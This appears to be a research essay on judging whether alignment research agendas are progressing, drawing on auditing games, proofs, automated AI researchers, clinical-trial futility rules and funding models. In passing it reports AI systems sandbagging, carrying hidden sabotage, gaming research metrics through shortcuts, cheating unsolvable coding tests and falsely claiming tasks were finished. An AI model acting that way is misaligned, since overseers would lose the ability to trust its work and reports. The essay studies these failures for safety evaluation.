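The other example is faithful reporting. When a model knows something its user doesn't, it could say what it knows, or it could predict what the user would believe and say that. If the user grades the answers, both strategies get the same marks, because the user marks an answer as right when it matches what they believe. Researchers can already study this with questions they can answer and most people get wrong. Better still, they can trace whether a model's answer depends on what it knows or on what it expects the user to think. Making a model give the same answer in every conversation isn't enough to show progress, because the model might be telling everyone the same popular misconception.

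Structural proxies are good evidence only if the same process causes both today's problem and the future one. More capable systems might have faults that today's systems don't, perhaps because they understand their own situation much better, so a method that solves the small version of a problem could still fail on them. Failure on a structural proxy should therefore usually change an evaluator's mind more than success, because a method that can't solve the small version probably won't solve the large one, unless it relies on abilities that today's models lack.

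### Predictions made in advance

An auditor in a blind game has to name the fault before learning the answer. Other researchers can likewise write down what they expect an experiment to show before they run it.

Suppose a correct theory of how a network works has a 60% chance of predicting some surprising result, and a wrong theory has a 5% chance. A successful prediction then multiplies the odds that the theory is correct by 12. Once the result is known, supporters can adjust their theory's details to fit it, so they might explain it 95% of the time if the theory is correct and 70% of the time if it is wrong. An explanation after the fact therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.4.

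In a small example from Anthropic, an auditing agent looked at a model's internal features and guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then questioned the model and confirmed the guess. Few people would have expected that behaviour without looking inside the model, so the guess is better evidence for the interpretability tool than a plausible account of something the model had already done.

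Taylor and colleagues were careful about this distinction. Their blue team had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging before learning which ones were. Once everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried more techniques, including sparse autoencoders. Some looked promising, but the researchers did not treat this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them.

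Probabilities also let an evaluator reward well-judged confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Treutlein and colleagues report that their auditor gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each innocent model less than 50%. The auditor's score was therefore about 0.10 or lower. Someone who said 50% for all five models would have scored 0.25.

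A team can game advance predictions by choosing safe ones, or by making fifty and publicising the three that came true. An evaluator should ask for the whole list, and ask a sceptic how likely each result would be if the theory were wrong. A failed prediction counts against the theory, but often not decisively. In the 60% example, it would multiply the odds that the theory is right by about 0.42. If a team makes no risky predictions, its theory hasn't failed a test, but there is little evidence for it either.

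### What a proof leaves uncertain

Anyone can check a proof, and no later experiment will overturn it, but it establishes only what follows from its assumptions. For example, the Alignment Research Center's theorems are about networks with random weights.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a particular training procedure will produce a mixture of models that meets every training requirement. They assume that one model could meet all of them with room to spare, and that ordinary training will reliably find a good enough model however the developers weight the requirements. They say clearly that they haven't shown the second assumption to be true of real training. An engineer who accepts the proof still has to find out whether that assumption holds for a large language model.

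If a safety proof depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding in a real system, there is only a 59% chance that all five hold. An evaluator should ask which of them anyone has tested. The easiest way to game a proof is to choose assumptions that make the theorem easy to prove, or to define "safe" so that it covers little of what people worry about. Checking the assumptions and definitions matters more now that AI systems can find difficult proofs, because a team can produce many theorems without proving the right things.

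The lack of a proof is usually weak evidence against an agenda. Engineers built neural networks that work very well long before anyone could prove much about why they work. A missing proof would be stronger evidence if the agenda depended on a particular theorem that its supporters had expected to prove by now.

Proofs that something is impossible can be more useful for deciding where to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ fresh requirements to estimate their gap to within $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes about four times as many. A researcher who had hoped to manage with far fewer must assume more about the requirements or estimate something easier, because cleverer statistics won't be enough.

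### How reliable are the experts?

All these indicators require someone to judge, for example, whether a planted fault is realistic or an assumption is reasonable. Evaluators usually ask experts, who often disagree even about finished work. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed about roughly 35%. A repeat in 2021 found a similar level.

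Reviewers may be no better at predicting influence. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers but had some correlation among rejected ones, so the reviewers could probably recognise weak papers better than they could rank good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, as the long-neglected papers described earlier show. Still, an evaluator choosing between two respectable agendas should not rely much on a small difference in expert ratings.

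Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on alignment agendas, and alignment experts also disagree about what should count as progress. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks complains that the field relies too much on the opinions of a few leading figures, and proposes judging auditing research by how much each new tool improves an AI auditor's success rate. One critic replied that bad measures are worse than none and that good scientists judge theories by whether they make powerful new predictions. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought this one could become good. Another researcher thought the hard and valuable part was building models that current methods fail on, since a method often works either nearly always or almost never on a given model.

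An evaluator doesn't have to settle that argument to learn whose judgement to trust. Before the next auditing game, the organisers could ask each expert how likely each method is to succeed, and score the answers. This would also help with experts who favour their friends' work or their own field, because the bias would lower their scores. The evaluator could then give more weight to an expert with a good record who says that an agenda is unpromising, and less to one who has never recognised good work early. But these forecasts would cover results that arrive within months, and someone could be very good at predicting which tool will win the next game and still have little idea which agenda will matter in ten years.

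## How do deadlines and AI researchers change what silence means?

An agenda may also have less than ten years. An alignment method helps only if it is ready before developers build the systems it is supposed to make safe. A lack of results therefore bears on both whether the agenda can work at all and whether it can work in time. The answers to those two questions can differ widely, as they did for MIRI's new directions.

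Suppose an evaluator thinks an idea has a 60% chance of being sound and that a sound idea would need another ten years on average. The constant-rate model from earlier gives the following results as silent years pass, if the dangerous systems arrive in three years or in twenty.

| Silent years so far | Chance the idea is sound | Chance of success by year 3 | Chance of success by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
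| 0 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

After two years, the idea is still more likely than not to be sound, but with the short deadline it has only a 5% chance of helping. Very little of that drop is due to the silence. In the first year, the loss of time alone would lower the chance from 16% to 11%, and the silence lowers it only from 11% to 10%. An evaluator who closes the agenda at this point should record that it ran out of time, so that nobody later takes the decision as evidence against the theory.

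Nobody knows the real deadline. A simple way to allow for this is to let it arrive at random, at a rate of $\delta$ per year. If $q$ is the chance that the idea is sound and a sound idea succeeds at rate $\lambda$, the chance that success comes first is

$$q\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\delta}.$$

With $q = 0.6$, an expected wait of ten years and an expected deadline of five, this chance is 0.2. If AI systems speed up both the agenda and the development of more capable AI tenfold, it is still 0.2. If they speed up AI development tenfold but the agenda only twofold, it falls to about 0.05. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls this uneven speedup "a recipe for disaster", because safety work would still depend on slow, scarce humans while AI labour did the other work.

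### Counting effort instead of years

If AI agents do much of the research, an evaluator should measure the wait in useful effort rather than years. Suppose an agenda has a 0.2 prior probability of working and an expected wait of ten years at its present level of effort. One silent year at that level lowers the probability that it works to about 0.18. A silent year with ten times the useful effort is equivalent to ten years at the present level, and lowers the probability to about 0.08.

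Ten times the labour usually produces much less than ten times the useful effort. Suppose agents can do half of the agenda's work ten times as fast, perhaps the coding and experiments, while people still need as long as before to decide what the results mean. A year's work then takes 0.55 years, so the agenda moves only about 1.8 times as fast and a silent year leaves the probability at 0.17. An evaluator therefore needs to know which parts of an agenda AI systems can do.

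AI systems can clearly do a lot of mathematics. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

Even so, a single failed attempt by an AI prover is only weak evidence that a conjecture can't be proved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. The model had fully solved 63% of these and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI released nothing on more than 90% of the problems, so silence was the normal outcome. If such an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of proving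 a provable conjecture, a failure multiplies the odds that the conjecture is provable by about 0.9.

If an alignment agenda needs a proof of a theorem, its researchers can now buy many AI attempts at the proof cheaply, but only once they have stated the theorem precisely. ARC's formal version of its claim about matching sampling is probably precise enough for an AI system to look for a counterexample. But nobody has yet defined what to reward, so that part of ARC's agenda has no statement for an AI system to try to prove.

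### Can AI systems choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide which experiments to run. Its eight machine learning tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with at least two trying each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

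Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, however much computing they used, has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

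These tasks suit AI systems unusually well because each came with a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, an older model's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts could see the score. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

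Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts produced no original ideas either, so the result may be due more to the 40-hour tasks than to the AI systems. Still, these results aren't evidence that agents will supply a new idea to an agenda that needs one.

The test also leaves out the choice of problem, and models seem weaker at that. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to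 pick better questions. In both cases the judges could only say which proposal looked better, and an unpopular proposal may turn out to be the valuable one.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also put their recent trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. If the extrapolation were right, the chance of arriving in time would fall from 18% to 11% for the idea with a 60% chance of being sound and a ten-year wait.

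### Agents that optimise alignment measures

Some agents already work on alignment itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine of them a small version of the problem of supervising an AI system smarter than its overseers. A weak model labels examples, with many mistakes, and the researcher has to use those labels to train a stronger model well. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

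$$PGR = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 70% with the teacher's, the score is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the stronger model's own first guesses, which were poor there. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's ordinary training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they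 hadn't drawn out the larger model's own judgements properly, so the method might still work on it, but they could infer little about the larger model from the agents' success on small ones.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On the coding data, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. Wen and colleagues had expected some cheating but did not anticipate these methods.

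AI researchers change the weight of a success as well as a silence. Suppose human researchers working on a sound approach have a 30% chance of raising some score, and those working on an unsound one have a 2% chance. A success multiplies the odds that the approach is sound by 15, and a failure multiplies them by 0.71. Now suppose AI agents try hundreds of variants, which raises the chances to 90% and 60%. A success then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, while a failure multiplies them by 0.25. Failure is now more informative than success, because the agents can often raise the score even when the approach is unsound.

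Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), took more care to limit false successes. Their agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, an agent had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and its score was the geometric mean of the improvements. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one and 10% on the other would give 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. An agent that made no progress on one benchmark would get zero, however well it did on the others. A monitor checked the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before it saw the result, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards.

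For all ten faults, the top method also did better than the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always to automated audits in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise just one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result and each winning method was the best of about 150. The main experiments also used small models. Still, the results make it plausible that agents can do a lot of useful work on faults that have several good measures.

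### Work that nobody can score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, starting with work that tries to improve a number. Next is ordinary science, which researchers can check with experiments or with formal methods such as proof. People can check the rest, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing. This includes philosophy, forecasts about the distant future, and much of agent foundations. It doesn't include general relativity, which was a major conceptual advance but which astronomers could test. People have often failed to agree on conceptual questions, so Carlsmith expects it to be harder to tell whether an AI system is doing this work well.

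*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work slightly differently. Empirical research means running experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data for examples that reward bad behaviour. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to take over empirical research first, because it needs much the same skills as work on making AI more capable, which companies are already automating.

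Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt's most useful disagreement is about the design of tests. Carlsmith counts thinking up new experiments on how to supervise AI systems as empirical work, so he thinks agents could soon do much of it. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, because no one has a reliable signal of whether a new measure is good. Chen and colleagues' experiment fits Cotton-Barratt's view better, because agents found the training methods but people had chosen the ten faults and validated the benchmarks.

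Cotton-Barratt also describes a way better automation could do harm. Developers might know how to train an aligned system before they know how to measure alignment accurately. Agents that optimised the best available measure could then produce a worse system than people who followed their best guess about how to train it.

### Convincing mistakes

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that automated research could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model even if no agent was trying to sabotage the research. Before deployment, someone has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the model is to be pursuing hidden goals. The estimate depends on judgements that people make badly and can't check, such as how much an honesty test on today's models reveals about the next one.

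Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems' research mistakes would be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some won't look like human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more papers than anyone has time to read, and may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow. There are already signs of trouble on hard tasks. Given coding problems with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

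Their remaining reason is that agents with the same weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on one theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 20% chance of having hidden goals, and that each paper would always be reassuring if the model has none and would be reassuring half the time if it does. Ten independent reassuring papers lower the chance of hidden goals to about 0.02%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper would be reassuring whether or not the model has hidden goals. Ten reassuring papers then lower the chance only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher, and more papers based on the same theory could never bring it below 2.4%.

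Silence has the same weakness. Suppose ten teams of agents try to make an agenda work, each with a 30% chance of success if it can work. If their attempts are independent and all fail, a 20% prior that the agenda can work falls to under 1%. If there is a 40% chance that the model behind all ten teams cannot find the key idea, the prior falls only to about 9%. Wen and colleagues saw a mild form of this. When their nine agents weren't each given a different starting direction, they soon crowded into a few approaches and made slower progress. An evaluator should therefore count distinct attempts, preferably by different models and by people, and give much less weight to the number of agents.

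Carlsmith's more hopeful case begins with work that people can check. Agents as good as the best human researchers could run enormous numbers of experiments on supervision. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. If a method of supervision works on questions with known answers, people have better grounds for using it on questions nobody has answered. The agents wouldn't have to be superhuman at first, only good enough to help build the next stage, and Carlsmith thinks people could probably do most of the conceptual work needed to get there. He also lists ways the plan could fail, including agents deliberately withholding good work and a lack of time.

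Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ over the step from many checked results to one judgement about safety. Carlsmith accepts that this step is partly conceptual. The institute worries that a company may act on a wrong judgement before anyone corrects it. Debate and similar methods don't yet help much, because they break a question into parts but lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

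Chen and colleagues reply that in their study a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decided whether a fix worked. That is a good answer for faults people already know how to measure, but a person still has to judge whatever the benchmarks don't measure. On present evidence, Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for testing particular methods, and the institute's warning for deciding whether to deploy. An evaluator can accept both by counting repeated failures in automated experiments heavily against a method, without treating many automated successes as proof that a system is safe.

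### Which agendas face a sharper test?

New training methods for measurable faults face the tightest deadline. If AI agents spend months on such a method and can't beat simple alternatives on tests they haven't seen, its supporters can't easily say it just needs more time. Tools for finding hidden faults are in a similar position because AI auditors can try them on many models, but people still have to judge whether the faults planted in those models are realistic.

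Agents can work on part of ARC's plan, because whether its estimators can match sampling on small trained networks is a question with a numerical answer. Suppose a workable plan had a 50% chance of passing that test within a year at the old pace. A little over three times the useful effort would raise this to 90%. With the figures used earlier for ARC, a failure would then lower a 10% estimate that the plan is workable to under 2%, instead of to 7%. But a silent year counts for more only if ARC itself puts capable agents to work on the problem.

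In debate research, AI agents can search for proofs and run trials with AI judges much faster than before, but trials with human judges are still limited by how fast people work. In agent foundations, a precise conjecture that remains unproven after many different attempts now looks more doubtful than it would have in 2024. The search for the right definitions is hardly any faster, so silence on that work means about the same as it did before.

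If AI brings the deadline closer without speeding up conceptual agendas, they are less likely to be ready in time, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether they are right. But Cotton-Barratt argues that working out what AI agents should measure becomes more valuable if they are likely to make empirical research much easier. A conceptual agenda that produced even one better measure within a year or two could improve a lot of automated work, whether or not its larger theory was ever finished.

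## When should a funder or researcher stop?

A funder who has estimated an agenda's chances still has to decide whether to pay for another year. Researchers who run clinical trials face a similar choice partway through. Many prepare for it with a futility rule, which sets in advance how poor the interim results must be before they consider stopping. Stopping early can spare patients a useless treatment and free money for a better one, but a badly chosen rule can end a trial that would have succeeded.

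### How a trial becomes "futile"

Many futility rules use conditional power. This is the chance that a trial will end with a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the results still to come. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula as

$$CP = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

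Here $t$ is the share of the planned data the researchers have collected, and $z$ is the treatment effect so far divided by its standard error. $\theta$ is the value of $z$ they would expect at the end if the assumed effect is correct, 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose a trial is halfway through and $z$ is only 0.3. If the drug is as good as the researchers hoped, $\theta$ is 3 and the conditional power is 36%. If the remaining patients do no better than the first half, $\theta$ is 0.42 and the conditional power is about 1%. Many rules suggest stopping below 20%, so under those rules the trial would continue on the first assumption and stop on the second.

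Early trends are noisy, so projecting the current trend can lead researchers to stop too soon, even though it sounds more realistic than keeping the original assumption. Suppose a trial would normally miss a real effect 10% of the time. If the researchers check the data six times, and stop whenever they estimate from the current trend that the chance of success is below 20%, they will miss the effect 31% of the time. If they use the original assumption for that estimate, the figure stays below 12.5% however often they check, so Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the original assumption.

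LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib, illustrates the danger of stopping because of a projected trend. Halfway through, the trend gave an estimated 10% chance of success, and in 2011 the researchers stopped enrolling patients. If they had assumed that the remaining data would show the effect they originally expected, the estimate would have been 62%. When they analysed the fuller data a year later, the drug had significantly delayed death or the worsening of the cancer (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Some of the reversal may have come from a change in who assessed the patients, because the interim analysis used the trial doctors' own assessments and the final one used a central review.

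This doesn't mean that most such stops are mistakes. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* examined 52 trials that researchers had ended for futility. Many of the decisions looked reasonable if the current trend was assumed to continue, but under the original estimate of the effect, the conditional power was often too high to justify stopping.

Another measure, reverse conditional power, avoids the choice. It is the share of barely successful trials that would have looked at least this bad at the same stage. For LUME-Lung 2 it was 19%, far above the 2.5% at which Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping. This measure is close to the probability that a working agenda would have shown no sign of success yet, written as $1-s$ in earlier sections. An evaluator who can't predict an agenda's future may still be able to estimate how often successful agendas looked this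 unpromising at the same age.

### Treatments that work late

Immunotherapies help the immune system attack a cancer, which takes time. In a typical trial, patients on the new drug may die at the same rate as the control group for several months before the survival curves separate.

Suppose half of untreated patients die within a year, and a drug does nothing for four months and then halves the death rate. With 100 patients in each group, about 29 untreated and 25 treated patients would die within six months, and about 75 and 55 within two years. A two-year trial would have roughly a three-in-four chance of a significant result. But someone who projected the trend at six months would put that chance at about 9%, and would end the trial if the rule was to stop below 20%.

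*A change point-based analysis procedure for improving the success rate of decision-making* warns that delayed effects can lead to wrong decisions at interim analyses. *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology*, by an employee of the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, reports simulations in which these analyses could cause researchers to miss more real benefits.

A funder can allow for a delay by scheduling the first serious review after results should have started to appear. But an agenda's supporters should explain the delay before the work begins. Immunotherapy researchers can explain theirs by pointing to the steps by which immune cells become active. Supporters of an alignment agenda might name the definitions or software they have to finish before any test is possible, and the funder can check whether they finish them.

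### A drug stopped too soon and perhaps approved too soon

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 the company Biogen began two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled 3,285 patients between them. The main outcome was how far patients declined over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

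The futility rule allowed the trials to stop if conditional power, the estimated chance of success given the interim data, fell below 20%. Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab*, explain that the statisticians calculated conditional power for each trial but projected the remaining data from the combined results of both. At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The combined projection gave EMERGE a 12% chance of success and ENGAGE 0%. Biogen (2019) announced in March that it was ending both trials.

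Seven months later, after analysing the data collected up to the announcement, the company reversed its position and said that "the result of the futility analysis was incorrect" (NeurologyLive, *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive*). *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports that high-dose patients in EMERGE declined 22% less than those on placebo, a significant difference, while those in ENGAGE declined 2% more. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* gives the average decline in EMERGE as 1.35 points with the drug and 1.74 without it, a difference of 0.39 points.

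The rule assumed the drug would work about equally well in both trials and throughout each one. But Biogen had raised the target dose for about two thirds of the high-dose patients partway through. This affected more people in EMERGE because more patients joined that trial after the change. When the statisticians projected each trial's result from its own data, EMERGE had a 59% chance of success.

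Combining the trials was defensible. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that if a drug works equally well in two trials, a 20% rule wrongly flags each trial 9.2% of the time when it uses only that trial's data, and 4.6% of the time when it uses data from both. But if the drug works in only one trial, the combined rule wrongly flags that trial 17% of the time. They think crossing a threshold should prompt a closer look, and that the committee could have let the trials run a little longer to see whether the difference lasted.

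It is still unclear whether stopping was a mistake. A simple average of the two final results shows a benefit of 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03. Two trials of the same drug would differ by as much as these did about one time in twenty by chance. Only 55% of the patients had completed the study, so stopping early removed much of the evidence that could have settled the question.

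The FDA then had to decide without that evidence. Ten of its eleven advisers voted against approval (Medical Xpress, 2021). RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease* adds that the agency's own statistical analyst saw no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, based on the surrogate. An FDA memo concluded there was substantial evidence that the drug removed amyloid, and the agency considered amyloid removal reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

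The trial results themselves were a reason for doubt. Aducanumab removed a lot of amyloid in both trials, with only about 17% less removed in ENGAGE than in EMERGE, yet patients in ENGAGE didn't benefit. About 35% of high-dose patients also developed brain swelling visible on scans, though most had no symptoms from it.

Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. DOTmed's *Biogen to realign resources for Alzheimer's disease franchise* lists the reasons as the time and money the trial needed, likely advances by the time it finished, and the lack of a partner to help pay. Later drugs suggest that removing amyloid can help somewhat. *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* reports that lecanemab slowed decline by 27% and donanemab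 by 29%, but gantenerumab by only 6–8%. Neither Biogen's decision nor these results show whether aducanumab worked.

A funder of alignment research could repeat either mistake. If two teams try different versions of an idea and only one gets results, a funder who averages the two could close both. When someone proposes reviving an agenda that the funder closed too early, the funder may have only an attractive indicator to judge it by.

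### Does patience produce better research?

In 2011 the economist Gustavo Manso published a model of how to pay someone to try new ideas. In his model, the best contract tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, but pays well for later success.

Suppose a familiar method succeeds 60% of the time. A new idea has a 45% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it never does. Over two rounds, the familiar method produces 1.2 successes on average. A researcher who tries the new idea first, and returns to the familiar method if it fails, can expect

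$$0.45 \times 2 + 0.55 \times 0.6 = 1.23.$$

So the new idea is slightly better. But if the funder drops anyone who fails in the first round, the new idea gives an average of 0.90 successes and the familiar method 0.96, so a sensible researcher will avoid the new idea. If the funder instead keeps everyone on and rewards only second-round success, starting with the new idea gives the researcher a 78% chance of a reward, compared with 60% for the familiar method.

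Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect among biologists. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was fairly forgiving at the first review. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health were usually shorter and paid for a specific project. The researchers compared 73 scientists the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards but depended on federal grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the first and looked at how each scientist's output changed over time.

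The comparison suggests that the Howard Hughes scientists published about 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that did worse than any they had published before their appointment. This is what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

But the longer funding wasn't assigned at random. The institute tries to choose people who are about to do outstanding work, and its selectors may have noticed promise that publication records didn't show. It also gives its scientists more money and prestige, so the study can't separate the effect of patience from the effects of those advantages. Both groups were also unusually accomplished, and an average researcher might use the same freedom less well.

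In a laboratory experiment, Florian Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and could either adjust a known recipe or look for a better one in a new location. About 80% of those paid for profits in only the last ten rounds finished in the best location, compared with 40% of those paid for profits throughout and 60% of those on a fixed wage. This supports Manso's explanation, though a short game is very different from a research career. Neither study supports funding people regardless of what they produce, since the Howard Hughes institute does drop scientists and the most successful group of lemonade sellers was still paid for its later profits.

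### When only the researchers know how it is going

Patience is riskier if the funder depends on the researchers to report their own progress. Brett Green and Curtis Taylor modeled this in 2016 as a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the researcher can see the first, but everyone can see the second because it completes the project. The researcher may also quietly spend the money on something else.

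In the recommended contract, the funder guarantees support up to a soft deadline. A researcher who reports the first breakthrough by then gets a fairly short, firm deadline to finish. A researcher who reports none goes on probation until they report progress. During probation, the funder may end the project at any moment, with a constant probability. The ending is random because a fixed date would tempt a researcher without a breakthrough to falsely report one just before it.

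The short final deadline makes lying less attractive. Suppose breakthroughs arrive once a year on average. With a year left, an honest researcher who needs one more has a 63% chance of finishing, and a liar who still needs two has a 26% chance. With six months left, the chances are 39% and 9%. The shorter deadline cuts the honest researcher's chance by a little over a third and the liar's by about two thirds.

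Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains by making progress reports slightly burdensome for the researcher, and loses by making it harder for researchers to see their own progress. A funder is unlikely to end projects by lottery, but could extend a project for short periods without promising another extension. The harder problem is that the model relies on everyone recognising final success, which may not happen in alignment research. Someone outside the team has to check the intermediate steps, because a false claim of progress may otherwise go unnoticed.

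### Two weeks or ten years

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which stopped focusing on sparse autoencoders in 2025, aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory direction looks promising, and drops it if it doesn't. The researchers pause every few days to ask what they have found, and ideally talk to someone outside the project when the time is up. They then look for a measurable task on which their insight helps, and may choose the task after they have the insight. If researchers want to continue without such a task, the team recommends a single extension with its own time limit.

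The team responds to the charge that it is chasing quick wins by saying that people can treat the two weeks as a check-in. They can continue if they still have ideas, but they should choose to do so deliberately. They can also drop one approach and try another on the same hard problem. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs more time.

The two-week limit makes sense where good directions show signs of progress quickly. If a good direction takes two weeks on average to produce a first sign, and signs arrive at a constant rate, 37% of good directions will have shown nothing after two weeks and 14% after a two-week extension. If the average is six months, those figures are 93% and 86%. Two weeks without a sign would then be almost no evidence against a direction, and a team that followed the rule strictly would abandon nearly every good direction it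 tried.

*Playing in the dark*, a forum post, takes the opposite view. It compares making AI go well to poker, where luck outweighs skill for roughly the first hundred thousand hands, except that we get to play only one. The post concludes that short-term signals are weak evidence of long-term progress, and that the field should spread its money over many different bets, including some that sound wrong. It recommends following the example of venture capital funds, which commit for a decade and don't move money in response to noisy interim valuations.

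The case for variety is strong, especially when many researchers share one picture of the risk. But a noisy signal still deserves some weight, if less than a clear one. Venture capital combines long and short commitments. Investors commit their money to a fund for about ten years, but the fund normally pays each start-up in rounds and can refuse the next round if the company is doing badly. An alignment funder could likewise commit to neglected theoretical work as a whole for ten years and to each agenda for a shorter time.

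### How ARIA changed course

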